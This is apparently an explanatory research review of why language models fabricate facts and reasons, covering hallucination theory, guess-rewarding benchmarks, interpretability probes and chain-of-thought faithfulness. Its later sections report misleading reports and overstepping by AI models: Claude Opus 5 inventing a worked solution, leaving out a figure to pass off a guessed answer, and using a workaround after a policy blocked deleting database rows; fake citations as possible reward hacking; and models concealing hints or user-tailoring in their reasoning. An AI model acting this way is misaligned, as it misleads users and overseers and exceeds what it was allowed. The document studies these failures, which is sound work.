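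Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts appearing only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models' mismatch with the true distribution also rose. The theory subtracts this mismatch from the share of facts appearing once, so it is consistent with false statements rising more slowly than that share. Miao and Kearns found an effect in the same direction when they fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. These experiments support the link between rare facts and false statements, but they do not measure how much of a modern chatbot's fabrication comes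 from it.

### Which assumptions matter

Several of the theory's assumptions are unrealistic but harmless, including that the training text has no errors and that each fact has only one possible wording. Real text contains mistakes, which a model may repeat, and real facts can be worded in many ways, so actual error rates should be higher than the theory's minimum.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary and rare limits the theory more. Language models have been notorious for fabricating academic references, yet Kalai and Vempala point out that most papers appear many times, in other papers' bibliographies, on authors' websites and in indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the theory does not imply that a model must invent them. The researchers suggest in *Nature* that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The singleton argument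 also does not cover failures to recall facts that a model has encoded. The singleton rate sets a minimum for one class of error, and a model can fabricate far more than that.

Kalai and Vempala's original proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training text. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model could discover almost nothing under this assumption. In science, existing data make some untested ideas much more plausible than others, and they add a "frontier" of these plausible ideas to the theory. If a model's output on the frontier has an average probability γ of being true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods there is γ/(1 − γ), or one to one when γ is a half. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences.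 Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen. By this account, output that goes beyond the training text can include discoveries as well as fabrications, so a developer who suppresses all of it also loses the discoveries.

The theory's remaining condition is that δ, or a similar measure of mismatch, is small. Miao and Kearns increased the mismatch by repeating some training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the fine-tuning of one small model, its false statements fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Two GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10% when the repetition came early, and got worse when it came late. The researchers think repetition shifts probability towards facts the model knows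 well, and warn that the model may then bring up those facts too often.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model does not stop fabricating just because it no longer matches its training distribution. Fabrication depends on how much probability the model puts on statements absent from its training text. Assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that truths are rare, nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model matches the source. More training text does not help unless the model also puts less probability on unseen statements. A model can therefore avoid fabricating by putting its 20% on repeating birthdays from its training text, but not by putting it on a single date.

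### Why post-training leaves guesses in place

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" and so bring its errors below the minimum error rate set by pretraining, because it does not aim to reproduce the training text. It reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing, which keeps post-training from reducing errors further.

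Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, as long as the guess has any chance of being right, even if it is a random date for someone's birthday. This remains true when the model can use a search engine, because it still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

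The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score lower than an answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

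This shows what the tests reward, but not how much fabrication they cause. A benchmark does not change a model's weights, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The researchers argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the scores that developers pursue.

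Rewards during training could have a more direct effect. Naboulsi (2026) studied this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions about American case law, medicine and computing-related science. Across twelve versions of open-weight models at different stages of training, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without data on whether the citations were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

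Rewarding answers that look well sourced would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary instruction-following, since post-trained models are better at supplying what users ask for. Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. Rewards may cause the fabrication, but this is "not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

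Supervised fine-tuning may encourage fabrication in another way. According to OpenAI's preprint, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model was fine-tuned on facts that were new to it, fabrication could fall at first and then rise as training continued. A likely explanation is that training on confident answers to questions the model knows nothing about gives it practice at answering without a basis, as well as teaching it the new facts.

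Miao and Kearns cite two later studies of the same idea. Katie Kang and colleagues (2024) linked unfamiliar fine-tuning examples to increased fabrication, and Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues (2025) saw errors jump when models learned new facts. Miao and Kearns's own results suggest that repetition also matters, because fine-tuning on facts that mostly appeared several times produced fewer false statements than fine-tuning on facts that appeared once.

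### Penalties for wrong answers

Some school examinations discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models, with a penalty that depends on how sure the model ought to be before it answers. If t is the required confidence, a correct answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For an answer that has a probability c of being right, the expected score is

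c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer held with confidence 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2; the *Nature* version has the correct value.) The table gives the results for other thresholds.

| Required confidence, t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.6 | Expected score at confidence 0.8 |
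|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An equivalent method gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of its answer would average 0.6 points by answering and always get 0.75 by abstaining.

Penalties of this kind are decades old. The researchers also propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. A model can't determine how much caution an examiner wants unless it is told. The researchers also want developers to add such rubrics to well-known benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination attract little attention.

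Four leading models were tested on SimpleQA in February 2026 to see how this changes the incentives. The test included a simple safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the results without a stated rubric. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
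|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard greatly reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the researchers stated a rubric in the question, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

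With no penalty, part of the advantage came from changing the safeguard so that the model chose the better of its two answers, since abstaining was pointless. The clearest evidence for stating the rubric comes from tests without the safeguard. Under a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the researchers didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when they did. Telling a model to guess can also help. Under a rubric with no penalty, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, so some of its earlier deficit had come from caution.

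The researchers concede that ordinary users rarely say how confident an answer should be. A model might therefore learn to avoid guessing when the prompt states a rubric, but still guess when the woman in the aspirin example asks about her father's tablets. Tests that penalise errors without stating a rubric can check for this.

### When a model misjudges its own accuracy

One objection is that a penalty helps only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. At t = 0.75, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, so the model answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6 points.

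The experiment in *Nature* supports this. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. They did worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything. The models generally abstained more as the penalty grew, but not nearly enough. Instructions alone therefore do not fix the problem, although the low scores reveal overconfidence that would not show up in an accuracy figure.

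Training might do better if models have some usable sign of when they are likely to be wrong. The consistency safeguard suggests that they do, because it cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by only 7 without giving the model any new information. However, between 9% and 20% of answers passed the check and were still wrong. Comparing answers doesn't reveal a mistake that the model repeats. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A separate line of research examines whether a model's internal activations also register unfamiliarity.

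Calibration in this sense means that a model's confidence agrees with its accuracy. The pretraining theory relies on a different kind of calibration, the model's match with its training text. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday departs from its training text but may judge its own knowledge perfectly. Post-training can also weaken the agreement between confidence and accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

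OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge whether it can answer each one. Several groups have tried to teach models this judgement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites R-Tuning (2024), which instructs models to say "I don't know", and TruthRL (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to encourage truthful answers.

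### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Some researchers hold that no language model can be free of hallucination. Ziwei Xu and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim in a 2024 paper, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a correct, computable answer, and prove that every model hallucinates on some inputs. Kalai and Vempala caution that their own result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

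OpenAI's preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample to the broader claim of inevitability is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood.

Both sides can be right because they define failure differently. Xu's proof shows that no model can match the correct answer to every possible question, but that standard also counts "I don't know" as a failure. If only confident falsehoods count, a model can avoid failure by abstaining. Under that definition, the proof gives little indication of how often a model must fabricate answers to the questions people actually ask.

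The reply is less reassuring about useful models, since the database program can do very little. OpenAI's preprint itself cites theoretical work by other groups showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Abstention similarly loses some correct answers whenever a model cannot perfectly separate what it knows from what it doesn't. On SimpleQA, the consistency safeguard removed about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 10 right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for someone asking about a drug dose, but perhaps not for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

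## What happens inside a model when it invents a fact

Scoring rules that reward guessing push models towards answering every question, yet models still decline some. Something inside them must therefore distinguish, at least roughly, the questions they can answer from those they can't. Researchers have looked for this distinction in activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

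A single activation mixes many kinds of information, and its individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. Researchers can untangle the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. Each a measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so most of the a's are zero for any token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

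Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

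Swapping the two terms identified features for unknown names. In the middle layers, a few features separated known from unknown names well for all four subjects. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

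The researchers acknowledge that the labels are imperfect. A model can guess a fact about a name it has never seen and can fail to recall facts it has encoded. The features therefore track whether the model can produce facts about a name, which is not quite the same as whether its weights contain any.

### Switching refusal and invention on and off

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team altered them while the model was running. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation,

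x_new = x + αd

which has the same effect as making the feature more active. They then put 100 questions about unknown names to the smaller Gemma model, in a post-trained version that had learned to decline some questions. When they boosted the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, it declined far fewer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

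The researchers found both features in the pretrained model, before anyone had trained it to decline to answer. Post-training seems to have linked declining to a measure of familiarity that pretraining had already produced.

The features also affect recall. The attention that extracts attributes in later layers is stronger for familiar names than for unfamiliar ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature weakened this attention even for familiar names, and boosting the "known" feature strengthened it.

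Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, because features associated with being unable to answer are active in any conversation with a user unless something suppresses them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates features for familiar names and answerable questions, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model correctly names his sport. The model does not recognize the name "Michael Batkin", so it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model picked a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

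The same mechanism can misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, although the model could not produce one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too.

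These interventions show that the features help cause refusal and invention, which a correlation alone could not establish, but the features may not be the whole cause. The researchers had to push the features in Claude far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used large changes, around twice the size of the activation itself. The Karpathy answer is one example, so it does not show how many fabrications arise this way.

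The mechanism does explain why models fabricate so readily about subjects they partly know, because familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether a particular fact is available. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, similarly concludes that the mechanism tracks confidence and not correctness, after steering produced "Dubai" when the right answer was Paris. The Belgian aspirin trial may be a case of this kind, since aspirin is a very familiar subject and the woman's question contained no strange name that might have prompted the model to decline.

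### Probes for truth

Familiarity is a property of the question. A model might also register whether a particular answer is true, and researchers test for this with probes. They collect correct and incorrect answers, record an activation x as the model processes each one, and fit a rule such as

score = w · x + c

so that correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. If the rule works on answers that it was not fitted to, the activations must contain information related to truth.

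Some of this information is present before the model starts to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that a small Gemma model had answered, and found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The feature was also active in news text about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

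Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more knowledge than their answers express. They measured knowledge of a fact as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

If a model produces two correct wordings of an author's name and three wrong names, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the correct wording scores higher in five of them, K is 5/6. K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that the model labels an answer "True" when asked to check it. Internal scores come from a probe. The team calls a fact hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does.

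The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external K, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of the questions, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

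This finding fits the evidence that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. It is weaker evidence that a model "knows" its answer is false in any sense that could affect what it writes. The researchers trained the probe to read the activations using about 2,000 questions with marked answers, and the model may have no component that reads them the same way. They also compared the probe with only three external scores, so a better external score might narrow the gap. Still, choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest gave 12% more correct answers than the model's usual method. The gain could have been much larger if the model had ever produced the answers the probe would have ranked highest.

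Probes are less dependable on new kinds of question. The training and test questions in *Inside-Out* covered the same four relations: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported that probes trained on simple statements failed when a "not" was added. Such a probe has probably learned something that correlates with truth in its training examples, such as how often people write a statement, rather than truth itself.

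### Confident answers in Claude Opus 5

In models that think before answering, signs of doubt sometimes appear in the thinking in plain English. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's reinforcement learning. Claude models summarised the episodes and read about 400 in full, and a person checked the notable claims. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the clearest worrying pattern was that the model often stated a final answer more confidently than its thinking supported. Most of the cases involved mathematics.

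One case was a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its thinking, the model wrote that B was the typical answer to such puzzles and chose B because it could not make out the pattern. In its reply to the user, it wrote that the diagonals had to meet when the cube was folded and that only one option allowed this. The thinking contained no such analysis, so the model had fabricated its account of how it reached the answer, although B itself might have been correct.

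Anthropic also found rarer cases in which the model's final answer differed from the one it reached in its thinking. When rating how likely some code was to compile, the model repeatedly settled on 0.85 and then answered 0.82. Such a small, unexplained difference suggests that the thinking only loosely determines the answer, more than it suggests an attempt to mislead.

Anthropic found a less excusable case while monitoring its internal use of the model. The model had to calculate a firm's working capital and got 3,300, which was not among the answer options. It tried to guess the answer key and chose 3,600. It wrote in its thinking that showing one of the figures, 2,400, would expose the inconsistency, so it left that figure out and presented 3,600 as the result of the subtraction. Misleading accounts at least this serious appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

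Anthropic reports only "a surprising number of cases" of overconfident answers and gives no rate. Episodes from training may also differ from ordinary use, although people who tried the model before release also complained of overconfidence and invented data. Opus 5 got a near-perfect score on a formal test of overconfidence, but the test measured only whether the model read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 5* that, given the other findings, the score points to a problem with the test.

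### Turning activations into descriptions

Thinking text records only what the model writes down. To look for signs of fabrication that it does not write down, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had introduced two months earlier. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error

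‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation hard to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. After training, the systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, then checked the results in other ways. In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed references to rabbits in a description to references to mice, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions therefore capture, though incompletely, something that influences the output.

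The verbaliser's explanations also contain fabrications. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims repeated over several tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Researchers could check these claims against the text the model was reading, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about its internal state because, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out, there is no ground truth for the underlying computation.

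For Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to search for mismatches between the model's internal state and its visible behaviour. Another Claude model grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. One group consisted of invented facts that the model internally represented as fabrications. In another group, by contrast, the model took destructive actions, and the descriptions sometimes referred to permission that the user had never given. In one case, the model used a workaround after a policy blocked it from deleting rows in a database. The descriptions just before it acted suggested that it represented the user as having already agreed.

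The evidence of "fabrication awareness" is suggestive but limited. Anthropic selected transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, and most came from an early snapshot of the model, so they cannot show how common the pattern is in the released version. The system card gives neither a count nor an example for this group. It also does not report how often descriptions mention fabrication when the model states a true fact, so readers can't tell how much such a mention means.

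The verbaliser might also be the source of the judgement. It is a copy of a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that the activation does not encode. If an activation contained the details of a trial in Belgian postal workers, a verbaliser might describe them as invented because they look invented, even if the original model had not represented them that way.

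In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. From this timing, the team concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A different method supported this reading by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and had relied more on that result than on the tool's.

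### Confabulation, indifference or lying

These findings bear on how to describe fabrication. A confabulating patient does not know that the story is false. A liar says something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility, which he called bullshit, in which the speaker does not care whether a statement is true and so, unlike a liar, does not have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

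Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense, fits language models better than "hallucination" or "confabulation", because those terms wrongly suggest that a model has malfunctioned when it states a falsehood. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit, they argue, depends on whether it can have intentions or whether its designers' intentions count.

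One objection is that a program with no attitudes cannot be sincere or indifferent to the truth. This objection does not apply to soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, but a pocket calculator lacks that concern too and nobody accuses it of bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that designers built chatbots to produce convincing text. That was a fair description of pretraining, but developers now also train models to be accurate and to decline questions. The experiments on familiar names show that this training has some effect, since an internal measure of what the model can recall influences whether it answers.

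All three descriptions are easier to test when they refer to what happens inside the model rather than to its character. The table gives each one in those terms.

| Description | Inside the model | Effect of changing the internal sign of falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Nothing marks the statement as false, or the model represents it as true | There is no such sign to change |
| Indifference | A sign of doubt or falsity is present | The model makes the same statement anyway |
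| Lying | A sign of falsity is present before the statement | What the model states or conceals changes |

If the descriptions are accurate, the imagined permission to delete database rows best fits confabulation. So does the Karpathy answer, because the model's internal signals indicated familiarity when they should have indicated ignorance. The cube puzzle looks more like indifference, because the model's thinking showed that B was a guess, but its reply took the form of a worked solution, the usual form for such replies.

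The working-capital answer comes closest to a lie. The model's thinking contained the correct result and a proposal to leave out one figure because it would reveal the substitution. The argument against calling this a lie would be that the thinking text did not reflect the process that produced the answer. That is possible, but the reply did leave out the figure, as proposed.

A model can internally label something as fabricated without lying. When it writes a short story, it presumably represents the characters as invented, but it isn't deceiving anyone. The model also may not be able to report the label. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Models could identify the concept only in some conditions, so they can sometimes report their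 internal states, but not reliably.

A better test for lying would compare what a model states with what it says when it is under no pressure. The MASK benchmark does this by asking a model a question, then pressuring it to contradict its answer. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes contradicted itself in this way, slightly more often than two other recent Claude models. But the pressure in MASK comes from the user or the developer, while the woman who asked about aspirin did not pressure the model to invent a trial. To test spontaneous fabrications, researchers would need to find a sign of falsity that appears before the invented detail, suppress it, and see whether the model's answer changes. The Opus 5 findings include no such experiment.

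What developers should do depends on whether the model has an internal sign that a trial is invented, and on how it uses that sign. If it has none, they have to give it a source to check against. If it has one but does not use it, they may be able to train it to decline when the sign appears, much as post-training seems to have done with unfamiliar names in Gemma. If it uses the sign to hide its inventions, penalising the ones people catch could also teach it to hide them better.

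## When models invent explanations of their own reasoning

Claude Opus 5 guessed B in the cube-folding puzzle but told the user that the diagonals had to meet. The explanation could be recognized as false because the model's thinking recorded the guess. Users often have no such record. If they ask a model how it reached an answer, they get more generated text, which may not describe what happened. People also give sincere but false accounts of why they did something. Psychologists call this confabulation too, although it concerns reasons rather than memories of events.

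### False reasons in people

Some of the best-known cases involve split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. He used his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to pick out a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which handled speech, had not seen the snow. When they asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

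Healthy people also invent explanations of their own reasoning. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. They cited differences between the stockings instead.

In experiments on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people comparing chatbot answers, and they noticed 9% of 200 swaps. Some people may have registered a swap without reporting it, since their reasons fitted the answer they had originally picked.

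The experimenters knew what the explanations left out because they had set up the real cause. Most tests of language models work the same way, but researchers can also examine a model's computation directly.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They approximated parts of the network with features that people can interpret, then mapped how these features influence each other. For 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. In the path that estimates the size of the sum, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the path that finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest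 to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer of 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method.

Part of the explanation is close to the truth, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced computation includes no carried 1, and the model didn't need one because it also estimated the size of the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from training text in which many people describe carrying the 1. Its method of adding came from adjustments to its weights, which no text describes. The answer is a confabulation in the ordinary sense, because the model fills a gap with the usual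 explanation and nothing in the experiment suggests an intent to deceive.

The model described the steps as things it had done, although "how did you get that?" often means "show me that it's right", and carrying the 1 does show that. The tracing method is also incomplete, which is a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers say that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it could have missed a carrying step. They do have direct evidence that the last-digit feature matters. The same feature helps the model predict the year of a journal volume, and when they swapped it for the feature for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

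### Omitted, invented and incomplete reasons

The carried 1 in the model's explanation is an invented cause. An explanation can also omit a real cause. The people choosing stockings did both, because they left out the effect of the stockings' position and cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the Dallas features also made "Austin" more likely without going through Texas. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would be correct but would leave out this direct path.

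No short explanation can list everything that contributed to an answer, so an omission matters mainly when knowing what was left out would change how much a reader trusts the answer. Suppose the woman asking about aspirin mentions that her brother thinks their father can stop taking it. If the model agrees because of the brother's opinion but writes only about platelets, she will think it reached its answer independently.

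### Hints that models leave out

To detect omissions, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version in which the worked examples in the prompt always put the correct answer first, and models followed the pattern. The models' step-by-step reasoning gave other grounds for their answers.

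Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to think before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The measure is

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose thinking acknowledges the hint / all answers changed by the hint

According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its thinking 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Thinking that left out the hint tended to be longer than thinking that mentioned it, so longer thinking is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

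Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may simply leave out most of the working. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

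These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 changed answers three ways. A search for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. For hints in which somebody suggests an answer, the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. Models often mentioned the suggestion without presenting it as a reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet, so comparing either figure with the earlier 39% is a poor way to tell whether models have improved.

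*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most recent broad test. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions with no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained clues to the user's views. The researchers counted how often a model that sided with the user stated in its thinking that it was tailoring its answer, and merely mentioning the clues did not count.

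All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated less often that they had tailored their answers to the user's views when they had to infer those views from something like a browsing history than when a summary stated them. They also stated it less often when the clues came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped their answers did not reliably help, as it reduced the difference in unstated tailoring between tool and message for seven models and increased it for four.

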